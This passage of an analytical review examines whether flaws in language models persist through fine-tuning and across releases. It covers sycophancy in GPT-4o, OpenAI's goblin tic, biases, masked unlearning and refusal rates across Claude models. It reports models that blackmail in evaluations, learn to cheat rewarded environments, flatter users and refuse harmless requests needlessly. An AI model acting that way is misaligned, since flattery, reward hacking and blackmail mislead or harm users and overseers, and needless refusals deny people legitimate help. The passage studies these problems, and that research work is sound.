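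Kutasov and colleagues had similar success with documents. Training on texts about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through RL, but the RL environments rewarded harmless behavior and so reinforced the correction. The researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. Training a corrected policy against a flawed reward model similarly rewards the behavior that was corrected, and the evidence on bold text suggests that the behavior would return.

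### Whether fine-tuning makes biases harder to change

SFT may also affect how a model responds to later corrections. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, studied racial bias in Llama 3 8B. They gave the model social media posts in African American English and in Standard American English, and compared the probabilities it assigned to words describing the writer. If xᵢ and yᵢ are prompts containing the same message in the two dialects, the score for a trait t is

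$$q(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(t\mid x_i)}{p(t\mid y_i)}$$

A score of zero means dialect makes no difference on average. The team also compared posts with different content, tested prompts that named a racial group, and repeated the tests with occupations instead of personality traits. They then trained two versions of the model with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. One version had first gone through SFT on 100,000 general examples.

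The table combines the mean and standard deviation of the changes they report into a single typical (root-mean-square) change in score during DPO.

| Test | DPO only | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Traits, same message | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Traits, different messages | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Traits, race named | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Occupations, same message | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Occupations, different messages | 0.39 | 0.08 |
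| Occupations, race named | 0.82 | 0.03 |

The scores changed much less after SFT in five of the six tests. Barnhart and colleagues conclude that SFT "calcifies" a model's biases. If so, developers should correct a bias before or during SFT, because preference training afterward would have less effect on it.

The results may have a simpler explanation. A base model has not yet learned to answer as an assistant, so DPO has to change it more in every respect, and its associations with dialect could shift as a by-product. To show that SFT had made the biases in particular harder to change, the study would need to compare the base and SFT models after DPO had changed them equally overall. Larger changes were also not necessarily improvements, since the general pattern of hidden bias remained after DPO even without SFT.

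The study is also limited because the team trained only with LoRA, tried few model sizes and may not have used the best settings. The SFT data was not meant to counter racial bias, so the results do not show how a targeted correction would have worked. Some traits also still change after SFT. The use of bold text, for example, grew rapidly.

### Erased or masked

Two models can give the same answers after fine-tuning on corrected examples but differ in how easily the original behavior returns. The fine-tuning might remove the mechanism that produces the behavior, or it might leave that mechanism intact and add something that blocks it.

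A simple example shows why the difference would appear in further training. Suppose the log-odds of flattering a user are b + uv, where b is fixed, u is how strongly the network detects an opportunity for flattery, and v is how strongly that detection leads to flattery. If v is zero, the rate depends only on b, whatever the value of u. A small training step of size η that rewards flattery changes u by ηv and v by ηu, so the log-odds rise by about

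$$\eta\,(u^2 + v^2)$$

The first step raises the log-odds by 4η if the correction left u at 2 and only set v to zero, but by 0.04η if it also reduced u to 0.2. The model with the smaller u takes a hundred times as long to start relearning, although no test of their current answers could distinguish the two models.

In a relearning test, the researcher trains the corrected model and a control model that never had the old habit on examples of that habit, then compares how quickly they learn it. Faster learning in the corrected model suggests that the correction masked the habit, while equal speed suggests that little of it was left.

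The comparison should use models with similar starting rates and measure changes in log-odds, because a rarer habit looks slower to grow even when nothing is hidden. If every step doubles the odds, a habit at 1% needs about seven steps to reach half of all answers, while one at 0.1% needs ten. The control should also go through the same amount of SFT, on neutral examples. The dialect study suggests that SFT might make models slower to change in general. If so, without this control, the corrected model could relearn slowly and appear to have lost a habit that it still has.

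He et al. trained their corrected GPT-OSS-20B on additional insecure code, and some of its misbehavior returned. This comes close to testing whether misbehavior returns faster in a corrected model than it develops in a model that never had it. That comparison would also require measuring how misbehavior grows in a control model trained on the same examples.

Evidence from inside the network favors masking over removal, at least for knowledge. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity, comparing individual neurons before and after this training. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the facts rather than remove them. Their analysis suggests that some work much like a backdoor, in which a particular kind of input switches the model into different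 behavior.

Fine-tuning may affect facts and habits differently. A model stores a fact whether or not it is asked about it, whereas a preference for long answers might be little more than a changed probability of stopping, which training could reverse. Sycophancy seems more likely than a length preference to be hidden rather than removed, because the ability to recognize what the user believes also has legitimate uses. A correction that erased this ability would make the model worse at conversation, so a successful one has to leave much of the mechanism behind sycophancy in place.

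## What deployed models show

Companies rarely publish controlled comparisons of their commercial models like those described so far. A new release usually changes the data, the rewards and sometimes the pretrained model at once. Company reports are still the main public evidence on whether a flaw lasts from one commercial model to the next, and a few trace a particular behavior to a cause.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

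The most detailed account is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in tone, and OpenAI searched for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

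The words became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they clustered among users who had chosen a personality called Nerdy. Its system prompt included the instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language." Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". By those figures, the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it. But a third of the mentions came from conversations where nobody had asked for a nerdy style.

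The prompt explains part of the difference, since a model told to be playful will use more odd metaphors. To see whether training had also contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare RL rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the rollouts with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

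OpenAI gives neither the number of datasets nor the size of the bonus. The smallest number of datasets that produces 76.2% is 21, with 16 favoring the creature words. If the reward had no tendency either way and the datasets were independent, at least 16 of 21 would favor those words only about 1% of the time. A search through 50 reward signals with no tendency either way would have about an even chance of producing at least one such result, and OpenAI does not say how many signals it compared. However, the Nerdy reward was already the main suspected cause because of where the goblins appeared, so coincidence is unlikely.

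A more serious problem is that the comparison doesn't isolate the words. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to favor playfulness. Hahm and colleagues showed that selection can spread a word even when the reward model slightly penalizes it, as long as the answers containing it score higher overall. The Nerdy reward may have spread goblins in the same way. Comparing each answer with a copy that replaces the goblin with an equally playful image would show whether the goblin itself raised the score.

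OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, which left the other third of the goblin mentions unexplained. The company therefore tracked how often the creature words appeared during training, with and without the prompt. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it.

The log-odds formula gives this pattern if training shifts one tendency that both conditions share. Suppose a policy mentions goblins in 2% of its answers with the prompt and 0.03% without it, and training triples the odds in both cases. The rates become 5.8% and 0.09%. In percentage points, the second increase is about a sixtieth of the first, so a developer testing the default model could easily miss it. Across all of ChatGPT's traffic, it would still add a large number of answers that mention goblins.

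OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to everything else. That is the most likely explanation, but the two rates could also have risen together because of a shared cause, such as another reward that gave higher scores to whimsical metaphors on all prompts. Repeating the training without the Nerdy reward would distinguish the two explanations, but OpenAI reports no such run.

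Habits do not always move between contexts this easily. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes stray characters from non-Latin scripts that became more frequent during RL. They later became less frequent in the text users see, but not in the model's reasoning. In an audit of the answers alone, the problem would have seemed to go away.

### The further rise in GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. This drop came from withdrawing a prompt, so it is weak evidence of how training had changed the weights. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality but used the words more than GPT-5.4 had.

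OpenAI attributes the tic's persistence to a feedback loop. A reward for playful style favors some answers that contain the tic, so the tic becomes more common in rollouts. Some of those rollouts become SFT data, and the model trained on them produces the tic more readily. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

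The search showed that the words were in the data, but their effect on GPT-5.5 is an inference. OpenAI does not say how many examples there were or how many came from models trained with the Nerdy reward. It also gives no baseline, such as how often people mention goblins when answering the same prompts.

Although GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, it may still have been trained directly with that personality's faulty reward. OpenAI writes that training started before anyone had found the cause. The further rise could therefore come from the SFT text, from the same reward acting again during RL, or from weights inherited from an earlier model. The controlled experiments make the SFT explanation plausible, since Roe and colleagues passed a tone through 20 generations with text alone, but they cannot show how much the SFT text contributed to the rise in GPT-5.5.

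No published test isolates how much of the growth in the goblin rate is due to SFT. Measuring this would take one training run without the creature-word examples and another without the reward, and even then the two effects might not add up to the total. Suppose the SFT examples triple the goblin rate from 0.1% to 0.3%, and the reward then doubles it to 0.6%. Without the examples the final rate would be 0.2%, so they account for 0.4 of the 0.5 points of growth. Without the reward it would be 0.3%, so the reward accounts for 0.3 points. The two shares add up to 140% because each effect multiplies the other. The factor by which SFT changed the odds is a more sensible measure.

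An easier test would be to count mentions of goblins in GPT-5.5's answers after SFT and before RL. A high rate would show that GPT-5.5 already had the habit before its own RL began. It would not show whether the habit came from the training text or from inherited weights, unless GPT-5.5's post-training began from a freshly pretrained model.

OpenAI has since removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. Its published figures end with GPT-5.5, whose training began too early to benefit from these changes, so they do not show whether the fix worked. Because OpenAI made both changes, a drop in goblin mentions in a later model would not show which one caused it.

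For GPT-5.5, OpenAI relied on an instruction in Codex's prompt. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice and barred the model from mentioning goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant." OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction. The instruction suppresses the habit without retraining the model, so later models could still inherit the habit from the weights or from answers written without the instruction.

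### Emojis and apologies in Llama

Meta dealt with similar tics earlier, and its reports describe the reuse of selected answers more openly. Its 2023 report on Llama 2 describes five successive versions of the chat model, trained with RLHF. In each round, Meta used rejection sampling, selecting among the latest model's answers with the best reward model available at the time. It added PPO for the last version. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated candidate answers, and Meta trained the smaller models on the ones selected. The reward model's preferences could therefore carry over to smaller models whose own answers it had never scored.

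In the early rounds, Meta took the best answers only from the most recent version of the model. The third version was worse than its predecessors at writing rhymes, so Meta brought back the best answers from all earlier rounds. Those answers restored the lost skill, whereas old preference pairs in Hahm and colleagues' experiment helped keep an unwanted word in use. Keeping old data therefore preserves both good and bad behavior unless the developer knows which to remove.

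*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's 2024 report, describes six rounds of post-training. In each round, a reward model selected the best of typically 10 to 30 answers per prompt, and SFT on the selected data came before DPO. The reward model's scores also helped determine which examples counted as high quality, so a flaw in the reward model could affect the SFT data in both ways.

Most of that data was model-generated, and in the early rounds Meta noticed too many emojis and exclamation points in it. The team wrote rules to delete or edit the offending examples. It also balanced the share of examples containing phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize". Balancing is sensible for a habit that is sometimes appropriate, since a dataset with no apologies would teach the model never to apologize, even for a real mistake.

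Meta's report shows that unwanted habits were common enough in its post-training data for the company to write rules against them. Meta did not publish the rate of emojis or apologies in the model's answers before and after it cleaned the data, so the report cannot show how well the cleaning worked. It also does not trace either habit to a reward model. Annotators may have liked emojis, or an earlier model may have picked them up from the web. Such rules suit emojis, which a program can find by searching for characters, but not flattery.

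### The GPT-4o update

Mentions of goblins increased over several releases, but the best-known case of sycophancy came from a single update. OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 to limit the damage. The next day it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

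OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison called that explanation "relatively thin" and much preferred the second, which he compared to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025).

That second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes SFT on ideal responses written by people or existing models, followed by RL with several reward signals at once. The April update combined several candidate improvements, including ones to memory, data freshness and the use of user feedback. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers.

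Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but several changes that look harmless separately can together reverse the direction of training. Suppose the original mix of rewards takes 0.25 points off a flattering answer, and each of three changes adds 0.1 points. Tested separately, each change leaves a penalty of 0.15 points, so training still discourages flattery. With all three in place, a flattering answer gains 0.05 points. At a β of 0.1, this multiplies the odds of flattery by about 1.6, while the original penalty divided them by about 12.

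OpenAI did not publish how heavily it weighted each reward signal, or results from a training run without the thumbs-up reward. It called its explanation an early assessment and said each change "may have played a part." The account is good evidence that the company added a reward with a known weakness shortly before the model became more sycophantic, but weaker evidence that this reward would have caused the problem without the other changes.

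Before the launch, some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no test for it in its launch process. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update based on those results and later called this the wrong decision.

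The user trial was a poor safeguard against this flaw. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback the update had just turned into a reward. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, a model trained on those clicks will do well in a trial that counts them. The testers' vague unease was more useful because it came from a different source than the clicks.

The episode is little evidence of whether sycophancy survives further training, because OpenAI went back to the earlier weights, which removed everything the model had learned from the update. This is the surest way to undo a flaw that appeared suddenly, but a habit that grew over several releases, such as the goblins, may be present in every recent version.

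### Sycophancy and length in later models

According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI trained GPT-5 by scoring responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations (lower is better), the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and the reasoning version scored 0.040. In early trials with real users, the fast version was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o for free users and 75% less often for paying ones.

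The results from real users are more convincing than those from the fixed test, because the test resembles the training signal. If the same grading method produced both the test scores and the training signal, a form of flattery that the grader missed could survive training and go unnoticed in the test. The trial does not fully solve this problem, since OpenAI may have used a similar grader for the random sample of real responses. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the fall in flattery cannot be attributed to the new reward alone. Even so, the fall shows that a flaw in one generation need not grow in the next, at least when the developer trains against it.

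OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the versions released in August 2026, has no section on sycophancy. It does include results for emotional reliance, a related concern that OpenAI had raised after the GPT-4o update. In long simulated conversations, 96.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses complied with the company's policy on emotional reliance, compared with 98.9% for its predecessor. OpenAI considers the two models largely comparable on this measure. A model can flatter people without breaking that policy, so it is unclear from these figures whether the improvement in sycophancy lasted.

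Sycophancy fell between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, but "wet blanket" responses, Anthropic's term for excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing ones, increased slightly. A developer who measured only sycophancy would have missed that increase. Pre-release testers found Sonnet 5 cooler and more reserved in personal conversations, and some complained that it hedged too much on factual questions. This pattern looks like the overcorrection that Bharadwaj and colleagues saw when they trained reward models against sycophancy. Anthropic does not say which part of the training caused either change, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

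The GPT-5.6 report gives figures on answer length from four sets of health questions. OpenAI notes that such tests can reward long answers, because each additional statement is another chance to satisfy a grading criterion. It ran several models at different verbosity settings, estimated how much extra length raised scores, and corrected for it. On HealthBench Professional, an answer loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowers GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 56.6 to 54.0. The table shows the average answer length in characters.

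| Test | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,724 | 1,922 | 1,514 |
| HealthBench Hard | 1,693 | 1,794 | 1,450 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 1,717 | 1,919 | 1,511 |
| HealthBench Professional | 2,285 | 2,775 | 2,894 |

Answers got longer on all four tests between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5, then became about a fifth shorter on three while the scores improved. A length bias that accumulated unchecked would not produce this pattern, so OpenAI probably acted to shorten the answers, though the report does not describe how. Answers to the clinicians' questions in HealthBench Professional kept getting longer. The score rose by 15.6 points even after the correction for length, so at least some of the additional text may have been useful.

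### Refusals from one release to the next

Refusals have both increased and decreased between releases, and the most informative early evidence is an experiment in the Llama 2 report. Meta kept the amount of helpfulness data fixed and trained six versions of the model with increasing amounts of safety data, from none to about 100,000 examples. The versions with more safety data handled dangerous prompts better but also refused more harmless ones. The average score from Meta's helpfulness reward model stayed about the same, so it did not reflect the additional refusals.

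When Meta announced Llama 3 in 2024, it wrote that improvements in post-training had substantially reduced false refusals. It credited the post-training procedure as a whole and did not blame the old reward model. Given the Llama 2 experiment, a different balance of training data could explain much of the improvement.

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card states that developers had traditionally trained models either to help fully or to refuse outright, depending on whether policy allowed the prompt. This worked poorly for biology or cybersecurity questions that have a safe general answer and a dangerous detailed one. OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer that stayed within the safety policy. It reports that this improved both safety and helpfulness, in a comparison with the earlier reasoning model o3 and in controlled internal experiments.

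Those experiments are the best evidence in these reports that a change in the training objective changed refusals. They suggest that the older models refused needlessly partly because OpenAI trained them to choose between helping and refusing, with no reward for a careful middle course. This is a fault in the objective, which is different from a reward model misjudging answers. The improvement seems to have continued. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports fewer needless refusals and judgmental caveats than in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, along with safer handling of harmful requests.

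Anthropic ran six models on the same prompts, so its figures can be compared more closely across successive releases. It tested all six through the API, its interface for developers, with no system prompt, and most of them also with the system prompt from Claude.ai, its consumer service. The harmless prompts were about sensitive subjects but were appropriate to answer.

| Model | Refuses harmless request (API) | Refuses harmless request (Claude.ai) | Safe reply to harmful request (API) | Safe reply to harmful request (Claude.ai) |
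|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40% | 0.99% | 97.71% | 98.29% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.65% | 99.20% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.35% | 0.55% | 97.46% | 98.79% |
| Mythos Preview | 0.01% | – | 95.86% | – |
| Mythos 5 | 0.03% | – | 97.09% | – |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.49% | 96.94% | 98.51% |

Without a system prompt, Sonnet 5 refused slightly more harmless requests than Sonnet 4.6 and gave slightly more unsafe answers to harmful ones. The additional refusals were concentrated in questions about explosives, including safety procedures and regulation. The additional unsafe answers mostly concerned illegal drugs, where advice on reducing harm sometimes included specific doses. A reward model with a general bonus for refusing would have increased refusals of both harmless and harmful requests.

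With the Claude.ai prompt, Sonnet 5 was more cautious than its predecessor in both columns. Adding the prompt raised Sonnet 5's refusals of harmless requests from 0.59% to 1.54%, a larger change than the difference between the two models with or without the prompt. If users notice more refusals after an upgrade, the cause may therefore be new instructions rather than changed weights.

The near-zero refusal rates of the Mythos and Fable models are not fully comparable with the rest. Anthropic tested those models only with extended reasoning on, but averaged the Sonnet and Opus results over runs with and without it. Early users of Sonnet 5 found needless refusals more common when reasoning was off. They also saw more in earlier training snapshots, which suggests that later post-training made needless refusals less frequent.

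Needless refusals stayed rare in the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic reports that the model's rate of such refusals is among the lowest of recent models, and that it still responds safely to most single harmful requests.

None of these accounts attributes a change in refusals to a reward model. A reward model could be a cause, since the OpenAssistant reward model in the SEAL study began to reward refusals after its developers added preference data on harmlessness. But safety data, the training objective, system prompts and extended reasoning also affect refusals, and the reports give direct evidence for some of these. To attribute a change to the reward model, a developer would have to show that it overrated refusals of particular harmless prompts and that the policy refused those prompts more often as RL progressed.

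### What company reports can establish

Comparisons within one model support stronger conclusions than comparisons between releases. OpenAI measured mentions of goblins with and without the Nerdy prompt over the same training, so differences in data or model size cannot explain the result. The difference in sycophancy between GPT-4o and GPT-5 could be due to either. Finding the Nerdy reward's preference required access to the rollouts and their scores, so only OpenAI could have found it, and nobody outside the company can repeat the analysis.

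The published cases are a biased sample of habits. OpenAI investigated the goblin habit because it kept growing, and the GPT-4o update because the behavior was obvious within days. A habit that one round of SFT removed would probably never get its own report, so the public record makes noticed flaws look more persistent than they are on average. It also omits flaws that nobody has noticed, such as a slight preference for one company's style, which could persist longer because no one is trying to remove them.

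Companies also choose how to describe their results. Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, access to internal discussions and asked it to review a draft of the alignment section of Sonnet 5's system card. The review found no material misrepresentations, but noted that the wording in one place was "somewhat gentler" than in the internal assessment. It also noted that the text understated how many narrow categories of harm had worsened, although a figure showed them all. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these criticisms, but the reviewer was its own model, and the company chose what the model could read.

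Flaws are hard to track across many model generations because the tests change. Both companies warn that scores from older system cards may not be comparable with new ones, because they keep revising the prompts and graders. Each time, they retest a few recent predecessors, which covers one or two generations. Tracking a flaw over five generations would require a fixed set of prompts and continued access to the old models.

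The most useful new evidence on SFT's role would be how often a habit appears in the pretrained model, after SFT and after RL. Yang and colleagues could measure sycophancy this way in Olmo 3 because Ai2 had released the intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI could publish the same three rates for goblins in GPT-5.5 without releasing any weights.
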